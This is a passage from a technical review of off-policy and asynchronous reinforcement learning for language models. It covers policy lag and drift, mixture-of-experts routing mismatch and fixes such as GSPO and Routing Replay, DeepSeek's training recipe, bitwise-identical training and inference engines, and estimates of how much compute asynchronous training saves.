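All six methods scored lower with 16 updates than with 4. SIS raised the scores in every setting but did not prevent the decline. But GRPO lost only half a point, and three methods did not fall steadily, so some of these differences may be noise. The result does not contradict M2PO, because every method in the table except SIS uses the kind of clipping that Zheng and colleagues found to waste old data. Each SIS run keeps the clipping of the method it modifies.

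In *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (September 2026) identify a case in which old samples speed up learning. They study a version of REINFORCE that collects new samples only every S updates and uses neither a baseline nor importance weights. Each round moves the policy towards the old policy's probabilities multiplied by the rewards, as in the example with a baseline of 0. They prove that the method finds the best action for any fixed S. In the long run, the remaining error after T updates shrinks in proportion to 1/T, whatever the value of S.

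The benefit appears when the best action starts out very unlikely. With K actions and an initial probability x for the best one, on-policy training needs at least on the order of x^−(K−1) updates. With S on the order of 1/x, training needs at most on the order of (1/x)log(1/x) updates. For three actions and x = 0.01, these expressions give 10,000 and about 460 updates, ignoring constant factors.

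On-policy training is slow here because it updates each action in proportion to the action's current probability. If a fairly good action is already common, its probability grows quickly at the expense of the best action, which then rarely appears in the samples. With old samples, the target multiplies every action's probability by its reward, so the best action becomes more likely relative to all the others in each round, however rare it is. In a simulation with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0.3, on-policy training stalled for a long time at the second-best action, while training with S = 512 kept improving.

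The proofs assume exact gradients, positive rewards and a separate logit for each action. Wang and colleagues leave open how much of the result holds for language models. Because it requires positive rewards, the result does not cover old samples with negative advantages, which GRPO uses in every batch that contains both right and wrong answers.

### Lag and drift

M2PO was stable at a lag of 256 updates in one system and unstable at 12 in another. The importance weights depend on *drift*, or how much the probabilities have changed, and the number of updates is only a rough guide to it. Suppose each update changes the log-probability of a typical token by 0.001. If the changes are in random directions, they add up to about 0.016 after 256 updates, and M₂ is about 0.0003. If they are all in the same direction, the same 256 updates add up to 0.256, and M₂ is 0.066, well above M2PO's limit.

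Drift also depends on the learning rate, as in the software-engineering runs with regularized score centering, and on the stage of training. Li and colleagues plot only the first 400 updates of their runs because after that the policy changes too little for the gap to be visible, even though the lag stays the same.

The same lag can affect models of different sizes differently. In *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026) trained two Qwen3 models at a lag of 16 using token-level importance weights without clipping. At the same learning rate, the 1.7-billion-parameter model remained competitive with other methods, while the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell sharply and its entropy fluctuated widely. In a separate test that refreshed the sampling policy every 64 updates, the performance of models with 8 and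 32 billion parameters rose and then collapsed, much like that of the unclipped runs at lag 256.

Comparing the training engine's probabilities with those the inference engine recorded during generation measures the combined effect of learning and numerical mismatch, whereas lag measures neither. This may be why effective sample size was a useful warning sign for Huang and colleagues at lags of 10 and 12. The evidence that drift predicts instability better than lag is still mostly indirect, because the systems and models compared also differ in other ways. A cleaner test would hold the lag fixed, vary the drift, and check which runs fail.

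The distinction matters when a system decides which rollouts to discard. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* points out that long responses span more updates during generation, so a filter based on age would tend to remove answers to harder problems. It proposes scoring the partial response with the updated policy and averaging the absolute change in log-probability per token. If this change is small compared with that of other recent responses, the lag from generation is given little weight. The time a finished response spends waiting for the trainer still gets full weight, because the system does not score the response again during the wait.

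## Mixture-of-experts models: Qwen's controlled runs and DeepSeek's recipe

A small change in a language model's weights or arithmetic usually changes a token's probability only slightly, but mixture-of-experts models are an exception. Most of their layers contain many small networks, called *experts*, and a *router* that picks a few of them for each token. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 384 such experts per layer and uses six of them for each token, plus one that every token shares, so it activates only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. This saves a lot of compute, but a tiny numerical difference can change which experts the router picks.

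### How a near-tie changes the experts

The router gives each expert e a score z_e and keeps the K experts with the highest scores. The layer's output is a weighted average over this selected set S:

$$o=\sum_{e\in S}g_e\,E_e(h),\qquad g_e=\frac{e^{z_e}}{\sum_{i\in S}e^{z_i}},\qquad S=\text{TopK}(z),$$

where h is the token's internal representation as it enters the layer and E_e(h) is the output of expert e. The output changes smoothly with the scores as long as S stays the same. Suppose a router picks two experts and the three highest scores are 2.000, 1.001 and 1.000. The second expert gets 27 percent of the weight. If rounding in another engine raises the third score by 0.002, the third expert replaces the second and takes over its 27 percent. A change of 0.002 in one score has then replaced more than a quarter of the layer's output.

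Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often the training and inference engines choose different experts. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B in the inference engine and scored the same answers in the training engine. About 10 percent of the routers chose different experts, and 94 percent of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. The k3 estimate of the KL divergence between the engines was 0.0015 per token, compared with 0.00064 for an 8-billion-parameter dense model. When the training engine was made to use the inference engine's experts, the estimate fell to 0.00075. Differences in expert choice therefore account for almost nine tenths of the excess over the dense model.

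Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that a single update to the base version of the same model also changed roughly 10 percent of the experts activated for a given response. One update of policy lag can therefore disturb the routing about as much as switching engines does.

### GSPO's whole-response ratio

Zheng, Liu and colleagues belong to Alibaba's Qwen team, and their answer in July 2025 was to stop relying on the ratios of single tokens. Their method, GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization), gives each response y_i one ratio,

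$$s_i(\theta)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|},$$

which is the geometric mean of its token ratios. If the ratio moves past a limit in the direction that the advantage favours, GSPO drops the whole response from the update.

Qwen's researchers argue that the unit of correction should match the unit of reward, which is the whole response. They also object that GRPO computes each token's weight from a single sample, but importance weights correct a distribution only when averaged over many samples. A change in which experts are active can sharply alter a few token probabilities, but the likelihood of the whole response stays fairly steady because the model still predicts text well.

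GSPO's clipping limits are very tight, at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it. For a response of 10,000 tokens, a ratio of 1.0004 corresponds to an ordinary importance weight of about 55. GSPO gives that response a weight of 1.0004, so its ratio works as a test of how far the policy has moved and hardly corrects the distribution. Consistent with this, Yao, Chen and colleagues removed the weights from GSPO but kept the clipping, and the learning curves on Qwen3-30B-A3B with and without the weights mostly overlapped.

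In Qwen's test, with four updates per batch, GSPO learned faster than GRPO for the same compute, although it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. GRPO converged properly only with Routing Replay, a technique that reuses earlier expert choices, while GSPO did not need it. In a test by Ma and colleagues with eight updates per batch, GRPO without Routing Replay collapsed at step 120, while GSPO remained stable for all 180 steps and averaged 66.8 percent on four mathematics benchmarks. Adding their version of Routing Replay raised GSPO's average to 69.0 percent.

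### Qwen's first-order argument

By December 2025, the Qwen team had returned to token weights. Zheng, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, set out when these weights are a legitimate substitute for the weight of the whole response. If each token's importance ratio is written as 1 + δ_t, the whole-response weight is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\delta_t)=1+\sum_t\delta_t+\sum_{s<t}\delta_s\delta_t+\dots$$

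The token-level objective keeps only the constant and the first sum, so it is a first-order approximation to the whole-response objective. Like Han and Hu's surrogate, it is accurate only near the behavior policy.

The approximation gets worse quickly in long responses. For 1,000 tokens with δ_t = 0.0001 each, the exact weight is 1.105 and the approximation is 1.100. With δ_t = 0.001, the values are 2.72 and 2. With δ_t = 0.01, they are about 21,000 and 11.

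The Qwen study also explains what makes the ratio move in a mixture-of-experts model. Let μ_old be the inference engine's policy and π_old the training engine's policy under the same old weights, and let e stand for the experts that each one uses. Then

$$\rho_t=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid e^{\pi}_{\text{old}})}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid e^{\mu}_{\text{old}})}}_{\text{training–inference mismatch}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid e^{\pi}_{\theta})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid e^{\pi}_{\text{old}})}}_{\text{policy lag}},$$

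where every probability is also conditional on the prompt and the preceding text. Both factors must stay close to 1. In a dense model, only rounding and learning move them, but here a change of experts can move either one abruptly. The argument identifies what has to be small without giving a threshold, so the safe number of updates per batch is a matter for experiment.

### How Routing Replay works

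Routing Replay fixes the experts while the weights change. The software records which experts processed each token and makes the training engine use that set, S_rec, in place of its own choice:

$$g_e^{\text{replay}}=\frac{e^{z_e}}{\sum_{i\in S_{\text{rec}}}e^{z_i}},\qquad e\in S_{\text{rec}}.$$

The scores z_e still come from the current router, so the router continues to learn how to weight the recorded experts.

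The two versions differ in where the record comes from. Qwen used *Vanilla Routing Replay*, or R2, before GSPO. The training engine works out the experts under the old weights and reuses them for every update on that batch. The numerator and denominator of the lag factor then use the same experts, but the mismatch factor is unchanged. *Rollout Routing Replay*, or R3, from Ma and colleagues, records the experts that the inference engine used while generating the response, which removes routing differences from both factors. R3 slowed their training by about 3 percent and needed a few gigabytes of ordinary memory per machine.

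Both versions can bias the update, because they train a policy with prescribed experts while the deployed policy chooses its own. With R2, the first update on a batch is unaffected, since the training engine would have picked the recorded experts anyway. R3 changes the training engine's experts from the first update onwards. *Router Drift Control* (2026) analyses the resulting gradient bias in a single layer. With the input and the selected set held fixed, the derivative of the layer's output with respect to a router score is

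$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial z_e}=g_e\big(E_e(h)-o\big)\ \text{ for } e\in S,\qquad 0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

If the record contains expert 4 but the current router would pick expert 5, the update trains expert 4 on a token it would no longer process. Expert 5 and its score receive no gradient from that token in this layer.

The bias should grow as the router's choices move away from the recorded ones. *PR2* (2026) bounds the gradient error in terms of this change in the router. It proposes small predictors of how the router will change over the next few updates, so that the experts chosen during generation are closer to those the router will soon select.

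### Runs with one to eight updates per batch

Zheng, Dang and colleagues tested these ideas in runs that used hundreds of thousands of GPU hours, at 5 to 6 GPU hours per update. They started from a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and trained it on 4,096 mathematics problems with a reward of 1 or 0. They tested it on 90 competition problems, with 32 answers to each. They deliberately created a large mismatch between generation and training by using 8-bit numbers for generation and BF16 for training.

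Their baseline algorithm, MiniRL, is REINFORCE with a group-average baseline, token weights and clipping:

$$J_{\text{MiniRL}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu_{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_{t}M_t\;\text{sg}\big[\min(\rho_t,5)\big]\;A(x,y)\,\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

M_t is 0 for a clipped token and 1 otherwise, and sg again marks a quantity treated as a constant. As with truncated importance sampling, clipping depends only on the lag factor.

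Each update used 1,024 responses. To vary the policy lag, they generated one, two, four or eight times as many responses before training on them:

| Updates per batch | What stable training needed | Effect of Routing Replay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Importance weights | R3 brought no gain |
| 2 | Clipping and Routing Replay | R2 did better than R3 |
| 4 | Clipping and Routing Replay | R3 did better than R2 |
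| 8 | Clipping and R3 | R3 did better than R2 |

With one update per batch, the basic gradient with importance weights was the most stable method and scored highest. Without the weights, training quickly collapsed and entropy dropped sharply. Adding R3 reduced the KL divergence between the engines but did not improve the scores, nor did it prevent the collapse when the weights were removed.

Dividing each response's update by its length, as GRPO does, lowered the scores, but training remained stable. Zheng, Dang and colleagues expected the lower scores because the division breaks the first-order approximation by making each token in a 20,000-token response count a tenth as much as one in a 2,000-token response. Training can therefore remain stable when the approximation does not hold exactly, even if the biased objective lowers performance.

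Ma and colleagues had obtained a different result with one update per batch. Starting from a fine-tuned model, GRPO collapsed at step 60 and GRPO with truncated importance sampling at step 105, while GRPO with R3 stayed stable without importance weights. R3 alone also scored higher than R3 combined with the weights, at 71.8 percent against 70.1 percent. Zheng, Dang and colleagues point out that those runs lasted at most 180 steps and generated text in BF16. The difference in precision is a plausible explanation for the conflicting results. When both engines use BF16, differences in expert choice cause much of the mismatch, so replay removes much of it. With 8-bit generation, a large numerical error remains even when both engines choose the same experts, and only the weights correct for it.

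In the runs with two and four updates per batch, however, leaving out either clipping or Routing Replay made training collapse early. R2 worked better than R3 at two updates, but at four and eight it could not keep training stable, and its best score before the collapse was slightly below R3's. Zheng, Dang and colleagues suggest that R3's bias outweighs its benefit when the lag is small, and that this reverses as the lag grows.

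The order of the results fits this hypothesis, but the runs do not measure the bias. It is also unclear how much R3 is biased relative to the deployed policy. R3 uses the experts that the inference engine chose, and the inference engine also serves the model to users. Before the first update, R3 may therefore bring the training engine closer to the deployed policy, even though it overrides the training engine's routing.

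*Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) tested two variants of replay, and neither improved stability satisfactorily. One variant made the current policy use the experts that the old policy had activated. This resembles R2, which also failed in Qwen's runs when the lag was larger, so the two findings may be compatible.

Once training was stable, runs with different numbers of updates per batch reached similar peak scores, so extra updates affected how quickly the model improved more than how good it became. In a separate experiment, the team trained three versions of a smaller mixture-of-experts model, each first fine-tuned on answers from a different strong model, and all three ended with comparable scores. All of this evidence comes from math problems with checkable answers.

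### DeepSeek-V3.2's recipe

DeepSeek faced the same problem in a production model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) describes thousands of steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO and a post-training budget of more than 10 percent of the cost of pre-training. DeepSeek made several updates on each large batch of rollouts and added four measures to keep training stable.

*Keep Routing*, like R3, makes the training engine use the experts that the inference engine chose. DeepSeek (2025) calls it crucial for stability and has used it since DeepSeek-V3-0324, released in March 2025, several months before either Qwen or Ma and colleagues published their versions.

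*Off-Policy Sequence Masking* removes below-average responses that have drifted too far. It multiplies the reward part of the GRPO objective by

$$M_i=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } A_i<0\ \text{ and }\ \dfrac{1}{|y_i|}\displaystyle\sum_{t}\log\frac{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t})}>\delta,\\[2mm] 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The sum is the k1 estimator, averaged over the response. If δ were 0.1, the mask would remove a bad response once its token probabilities had fallen by about 10 percent on average. Because μ_old is the probability the inference engine recorded, the test covers both mismatch and policy lag.

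The mask applies only to bad responses, which are riskier than good ones when samples are old. DeepSeek argues that a model learns most from its own mistakes and can be misled by mistakes it would no longer make. The mask depends on the direction of the change, so a bad response that has become more likely stays in the update. But as always with k1, increases and decreases in token probabilities can cancel within a response, in which case the mask doesn't remove it.

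DeepSeek reports that the mask stabilized some otherwise unstable training scenarios. This is weaker evidence than Qwen's controlled runs because it does not show how much the mask contributes once Keep Routing is in place. In the Swift training library, the mask is off by default, and the user must choose its threshold. If the inference engine's probabilities are missing, Swift uses probabilities recomputed by the training engine, and the mask's test can then detect only policy lag.

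*Keep Sampling Mask* corrects a mismatch caused by the sampling settings. DeepSeek samples only from the most probable tokens. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the sampler drops the third. It then picks the first with a probability of 0.667. A training engine that ignores the cut-off still computes 0.6, so the ratio of training to sampling probability is 0.9 even though the weights are identical. Applying the same cut-off in training brings the ratio back to 1.

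The remaining measure multiplies the k3 estimate of the penalty on distance from the reference policy by the importance ratio π_θ/π_old, which adapts the penalty to off-policy tokens. If the reference policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the current policy gives it 0.005, the gradient of plain k3 is 99 times the token's score, and a few such tokens can dominate an update. With the correction, the gradient is 4.6 times the score, multiplied by the importance ratio.

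DeepSeek's objective still divides each response's update by its length, a step that lowered scores in Qwen's runs. Both recipes use clipping, and both replay the inference engine's choice of experts when they use a batch for several updates. They differ on bad responses that have drifted, which Qwen handles with token-level clipping alone.

### What DeepSeek changed later

DeepSeek released a preview of its next main model, DeepSeek-V4, in April 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company first trains separate specialists for fields such as mathematics and coding, using GRPO and a pipeline adapted from V3.2. V3.2's final stage was reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. V4 replaces that stage with *on-policy distillation*, in which the final model writes its own responses and learns to match the probabilities of more than ten specialist teachers at each token.

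The V4 report's post-training sections do not mention the sequence mask or Keep Routing. Both may still be part of the adapted pipeline, but they are less necessary because V4 uses kernels designed to give bitwise identical results in training and inference. If the two engines' results match exactly, both engines route tokens to the same experts when they use the same weights, although later updates can still change the routing. During rollouts, the behavior policy stores expert weights in the same 4-bit format as the deployed model.

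V4 also avoids a less obvious source of off-policy data, which can arise even when the weights have not changed. Other jobs can interrupt generation at any time, and restarting unfinished responses from scratch would leave too many short responses in the batch, because short ones are more likely to finish before an interruption. DeepSeek saves each token as the model generates it and resumes from the last saved token.

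Stale routing also helped in V4's pre-training. When the loss spiked, DeepSeek rolled training back a short way and temporarily used an older copy of the weights to choose experts, while the rest of the computation used the current weights. This *Anticipatory Routing* stopped the spikes, though DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why. The first-order argument cannot explain the effect, because pre-training has no behavior policy or importance weights. Keeping the routing steady may therefore help reinforcement learning for reasons beyond keeping the ratios close to 1.

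*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) keeps the sequence of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, and adds no new algorithms. DeepSeek attributes essentially all of the post-training gains to better tasks and environments. The training system, however, is asynchronous.

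## How much compute asynchronous training saves

The amount of compute that asynchronous training can save depends on how much of a model's training compute goes to reinforcement learning, and that share has grown quickly. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) compares the GPU-hours used for pre-training and reinforcement learning in the same model. For DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, reinforcement learning took about 5 percent as many GPU-hours as pre-training. For Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model released in October 2026, it took more than 1.7 times as many, using about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks. Cutting the compute for that run by a tenth would save about 700,000 GPU-hours.

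### Why generation sets the pace

A language model needs a separate pass for every token it writes, because each token depends on the ones before it. A response of 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 passes to write but only one to score. This loop can dominate the running time of long responses (vLLM, 2026). GPUs do less arithmetic per hour when they generate text, so reinforcement learning accounts for a smaller share of total arithmetic than of GPU-hours, as Lambert notes.

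In synchronous training, the trainer must wait for every response in the batch to finish before computing gradients, according to Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing*. Training and inference then both stop again while the new weights are transferred to the inference engine.

Suppose a batch has eight responses, of which seven take 10 minutes to generate and one takes 40. Training on the batch takes another 10 minutes on separate GPUs. A synchronous round lasts 50 minutes, and for 30 of them only one response is still running. If the inference engine instead starts a new response whenever one finishes, it completes eight responses every 13.75 minutes on average, and the trainer can keep up, so rounds come 3.6 times as often. If every response took 10 minutes, rounds would come twice as often, which is the most that overlapping two stages on separate GPUs can give. Any gain beyond that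 comes from not waiting for the slowest response. The real gain is smaller than this example suggests, because an inference engine usually runs the last response faster once the others have finished.

Some systems also send new weights to the inference engine in the middle of a response, so generation doesn't have to wait for a batch to end. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes this design in PipelineRL. It considers synchronous training too wasteful to be practical at scale, even though these updates add policy lag.

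Even in an asynchronous system, GRPO has to wait for all responses to a prompt to finish before it can compute their advantages. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) generates one response per prompt and uses the average reward of the whole batch as the baseline, so each response is ready for training as soon as it is finished. In a controlled comparison at a lag of about four updates, accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of that of a run with four responses per prompt.

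*Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* (2024), the early demonstration for language models, reports training LLaMA 3.1 8B as a chatbot in half the time of a synchronous run, with the same final performance. Online DPO, which learns from comparisons between responses, was the most robust to old samples, and larger models were more robust than smaller ones. Further attempts to save compute lowered performance. By 2026, Huang and colleagues described asynchronous training as standard for most large runs and put the usual speed-up at two to three times.

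### REINFORCE Zero

*Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent claim. It presents REINFORCE Zero, a method from NVIDIA Research and the company Inferact. The method first aligns the kernels of the two engines so that they compute identical probabilities when they use the same model weights. It then multiplies each token's update by its full importance weight, without clipping the weight or rejecting any responses.

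REINFORCE Zero trained stably for 20,000 updates and completed steps 2.40 times as fast as synchronous training with aligned kernels. It learned at lags of 2 and 8 on mathematics and at a lag of 64 on tasks with tools. A lag of 64 is unusual, since Huang and colleagues had limited their tool-use run to a lag of 2.

The method treats weight lag and kernel mismatch as different problems, although both appear in the same importance weight. Shen and colleagues argue that the effect of lag changes smoothly, so importance weights can control it, while kernel mismatch fluctuates and persists despite importance weighting. If both engines compute the same function, a small change in the model's weights produces a small change in a token's probability. A lower learning rate reduces that change, but mismatched engines disagree even if the model's weights never change.

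*Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) measured the mismatch between the inference engine and the training engine on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Among tokens with equal entropy, the median mismatch was 65 to 96 percent as large as the median change from one optimizer step. Two runs of the same engine with the same settings differed from each other almost as much as the inference engine differed from the training engine. An importance weight therefore partly reflects rounding that would come out differently if the engine scored the response again.

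Zhu and colleagues also measured a part of the mismatch that doesn't average out, which arises because the inference engine oversamples tokens to which it assigns too high a probability. This part was only 7 to 10 percent of the average mismatch per token during normal training, but it adds up over a long response. It had reached 51 percent when the run began to collapse. Importance weights change how much each sampled token counts, but not which tokens the engine samples.

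That last argument applies to lag as well as mismatch, because an old policy also tends to sample tokens to which it assigns higher probability than the current policy does. At a lag of 64, learning may also change the probabilities much more than rounding does. The better reason to align kernels is that it removes an unpredictable error, and the learning rate can control the gap that remains.

Aligned kernels do not remove the bias of token-level weights, and uncapped weights can still ruin a run, as they did in Bai and colleagues' software-engineering runs at the higher learning rate. Aligned kernels may explain why REINFORCE Zero avoided such a failure, but its runs also differed in model, task and learning algorithm.

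The figure of 2.40 is a ratio of steps per hour. It does not measure how many steps each run needs to reach the same score, so a run with more lag could lose part of the gain by learning less per step. The figure also leaves out the slowdown from aligning the kernels, because both sides of the comparison use aligned kernels.

### The price of exact agreement

Until recently, that slowdown could cancel out everything asynchronous training saved. In vLLM's demonstration with a small Qwen model, exact agreement made training 2.4 times slower. In tests by Zhu and colleagues on 64 GPUs, a step took 7.3 to 10.9 times as long with VeXact as with ordinary engines, partly because VeXact does not split the model across GPUs during generation. In September 2026, Marek and Ryabinin still considered it impractical to eliminate the mismatch completely because doing so makes rollouts less efficient.

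A month later, the vLLM project reported a much smaller slowdown. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, making its inference engine and the trainer produce identical probabilities for every sampled token reduced rollout throughput by 8.7 percent. Shen and colleagues report that the time for a rollout step on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is within 10 percent of the fast version's.

With 8.7 percent less throughput, generating the same number of tokens takes 9.5 percent longer. If generation takes up 80 percent of a synchronous round, the round becomes 7.6 percent longer. A system that is 2.40 times as fast as the aligned synchronous run would then be about 2.23 times as fast as an ordinary synchronous run. This calculation combines figures from different models, so it is only a rough estimate.

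In *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) obtained exact agreement between training and inference on Google's TPU processors. Their test used 64 TPU v5p chips to hold eight copies of the model, each split across eight chips. When several chips each hold part of a sum, they exchange the parts and all add them in the same fixed order. The trainer reuses the inference engine's forward computation and adds its own rules for calculating gradients.

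The Google team also describes a way to find the source of a mismatch in probabilities. They compare the probabilities from token-by-token generation with those the inference engine computes when it processes the whole response at once. A difference means that the inference engine itself is inconsistent. They then compare the second set with the training engine's probabilities to find any mismatch between the two engines.

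Fixing the order of additions can slow an engine down, because each engine is fastest when it splits its sums in its own way. Zhu and colleagues built a system called UniMatch that gives the same sum in any order. The Google post illustrates the problem with BF16 numbers, which are 0.015625 apart just above 2. Adding 0.0078125 to 2 twice gives 2, because each result rounds back to 2, but adding the two small numbers first gives 2.015625. If the engine counts in whole units of 0.0078125, the sum is 256 + 1 + 1 = 258 units in any order.

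UniMatch uses integers in this way to combine partial results in attention and in mixture-of-experts layers. For many other matrix products, each GPU computes complete outputs, so no partial results need to be added across GPUs. Over 300 updates of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the two engines matched exactly on all 16.6 billion response tokens. A training step took 0.98 to 1.04 times as long as with unmodified engines. The trainer's peak memory use rose by 21 to 34 percent, and supporting a new type of layer may require new kernels in both engines.

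Correcting for the mismatch also takes time. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, truncated importance sampling (TIS) lengthened each step by 15 to 21 percent because the trainer had to score every response a second time. Combining it with routing replay, masking and score centering added 35 to 47 percent. Score centering is unlikely to account for most of this increase, since it barely changed run times in Marek and Ryabinin's own tests.

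Training with the ordinary engines collapsed, and accuracy on AIME 2024 had fallen to 2.2 percent by update 300. Accuracy ended at 4.0 percent with TIS and 36.7 percent with UniMatch. A run that switched to the combined corrections at update 200, before the collapse, reached 35.8 percent. Each method was run only once, so the last two scores are effectively equal. The combined corrections also prevented the collapse, but each step took longer than with exact agreement.

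### From 10,000 accelerators to rented machines

Waiting wastes more compute as clusters grow. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) describes the system behind MiniMax M4, a model that MiniMax says has 2.74 trillion parameters, 66 billion of them active for each token. The system is built for clusters of 10,000 accelerators and contexts of up to a million tokens. If a cluster of that size stands idle for six minutes, it wastes 1,000 accelerator-hours. Long contexts also let the slowest episode in a batch run far longer than the average one.

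Keeping every processor busy can conflict with stable training. If the trainer takes rollouts in the order they finish, short episodes fill the early batches and long ones arrive late and stale. MiniMax's *Forge*, which covers the first version of the system, describes a three-way conflict between throughput, stability and support for different kinds of agents. MiniMax's solution included an asynchronous scheduler designed to preserve the mix of training data.

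For developers with small budgets, transferring the weights can be a bigger obstacle than generating text. An 8-billion-parameter model in 16-bit precision has 16 gigabytes of weights, and a full update sends all of them to the inference engine. This takes over two minutes on a one-gigabit connection, so most systems rely on fast links between GPUs in the same cluster.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this traffic. It freezes the original weights W and trains a small correction,

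$$W'=W+BA,$$

where B and A are two narrow matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a correction of rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row, so the trainer changes only 8,192 numbers.

Dirhoussi (2026), in *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs*, uses LoRA to run asynchronous training on separate rented machines. A rank-1 adapter takes up only a few megabytes, so the trainer can pass it to the inference engines through ordinary shared storage. A small program in front of the inference engines signals them when to load a new adapter. It also sends each continuing episode to the machine that has already processed its earlier text, which avoids repeating that work. LoRA makes asynchronous training possible on cheaper hardware, but it doesn't much reduce the compute needed for generation, because the inference engines still run the full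 model for every token.

### From throughput to savings

A system can complete more updates per hour and still save little if each update teaches the model less. The net speed-up is

$$S=\frac{h}{u},$$

where h is the throughput of the asynchronous run divided by that of the synchronous run, and u is the number of updates the asynchronous run needs to reach a given score, divided by the number the synchronous run needs. With 2.4 times the throughput and 1.5 times the updates, the asynchronous run saves a factor of 2.4/1.5 = 1.6. This is also the saving in compute if both runs use the same number of GPUs. If the asynchronous run uses more, the comparison has to be in GPU-hours.

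The ratio u depends on the method as well as the lag. VCPO's tool-use run needed fewer updates than the synchronous run, so u was about 0.73. After 800 updates with FlashREINFORCE at a lag of about 8, Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 67.1 percent on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 60.3 percent with GRPO at a lag of about 1. The two runs used different algorithms, so the result does not show that lag is harmless. If the asynchronous run levels off below the target score, the formula gives no saving, because no number of updates is enough.

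Failed runs and extra testing reduce the saving further. Let the synchronous run cost 100 units and succeed every time. Let p be the chance that an asynchronous run fails, f the share of its cost that the developer has spent before stopping it, and V the cost of extra validation. If the developer restarts from the beginning until a run succeeds, there are on average p/(1 − p) failures for each success, so the expected cost is

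$$C=\frac{100}{S}\Big(1+\frac{p}{1-p}f\Big)+V.$$

The following example is illustrative. It assumes that one run in four fails after 60 percent of its cost and that extra validation costs 5 units:

| Included in the calculation | Asynchronous cost | Saving factor |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput only | 41.7 | 2.40 |
| 1.5 times as many updates | 62.5 | 1.60 |
| Failed runs | 75.0 | 1.33 |
| Extra validation | 80.0 | 1.25 |

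If the other numbers stayed the same, asynchronous training would stop saving compute once about 46 percent of runs failed. This calculation favours synchronous training because it assumes that synchronous runs never fail, but runs with mismatched engines can collapse even without lag. If synchronous runs failed just as often and needed the same validation, they would use 125 units of compute, and asynchronous training would reduce compute by a factor of 1.56.

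The assumed 5 units of compute for validation is realistic if testing is frequent. The test that Zheng, Dang and colleagues used for their mixture-of-experts models requires 2,880 responses, almost as many as three of their training updates. Running it every 35 updates would add about 8 percent to the number of responses generated, and 5 units is also 8 percent of a run that uses 62.5 units.

How much compute a failure wastes depends on when the developer notices it. In both runs that collapsed in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the k3 estimate of the difference between the engines rose 12 to 28 updates before the gradient norm and the score changed. A developer watching this estimate could have stopped the run early or returned to a recent checkpoint. Other faults take much longer to appear. When Hu and colleagues replaced their filter for whole responses with one for single tokens, training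 collapsed only near update 1,200. Without any filter, accuracy stopped improving after about 4,000 updates, while the filtered run kept improving. A trial of a few hundred updates would have missed both problems.

If a failure doesn't show in the training curves, the developer may not discover it until the run has finished. All the compute used for that run is then wasted, and in the example the saving drops from 1.25 to 1.13.

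## Testing each update on the deployed model before keeping it

A developer can test the deployed policy after every update and undo the updates that fail. This can catch failures that don't show up in the training curves. Liang and colleagues proposed this method, called Monotonic Inference Policy Update (MIPU), in June 2026. Their premise is that an update can improve the training engine's policy without improving the policy that the inference engine runs for users.

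### Three parts of one improvement

Let π_k and μ_k be the policies that the training and inference engines compute from the weights after k updates, and let J be a policy's average reward. The change that matters to users is J(μ_{k+1}) − J(μ_k). Write G_k = J(μ_k) − J(π_k) for the gap between the engines at step k. The change then has three parts:

$$J(\mu_{k+1})-J(\mu_k)=\big[J(\pi_{k+1})-J(\pi_k)\big]+G_{k+1}-G_k.$$

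The bracket is the training-side gain, G_{k+1} is the gap after the update, and G_k is the gap before it.

Ordinary training aims to improve the policy in the training engine and ignores the gap between the training and inference engines before and after each update. Suppose an update raises accuracy in the training engine from 60.0 to 60.5 percent but lowers accuracy in the inference engine from 59.8 to 59.5 percent. The training-side gain is 0.5 points, but the gap widens from 0.2 to 1.0 points, so the deployed policy loses 0.3 points.

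Both gaps disappear if the engines compute identical probabilities. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a training system that makes them identical in some configurations. In a run with Qwen3-4B-Base, exact agreement slowed generation and did not change the reward curve. MIPU is meant for systems where the engines still differ, such as those that generate text in 8-bit precision (FP8) to save time.

### Proposing an update and testing it

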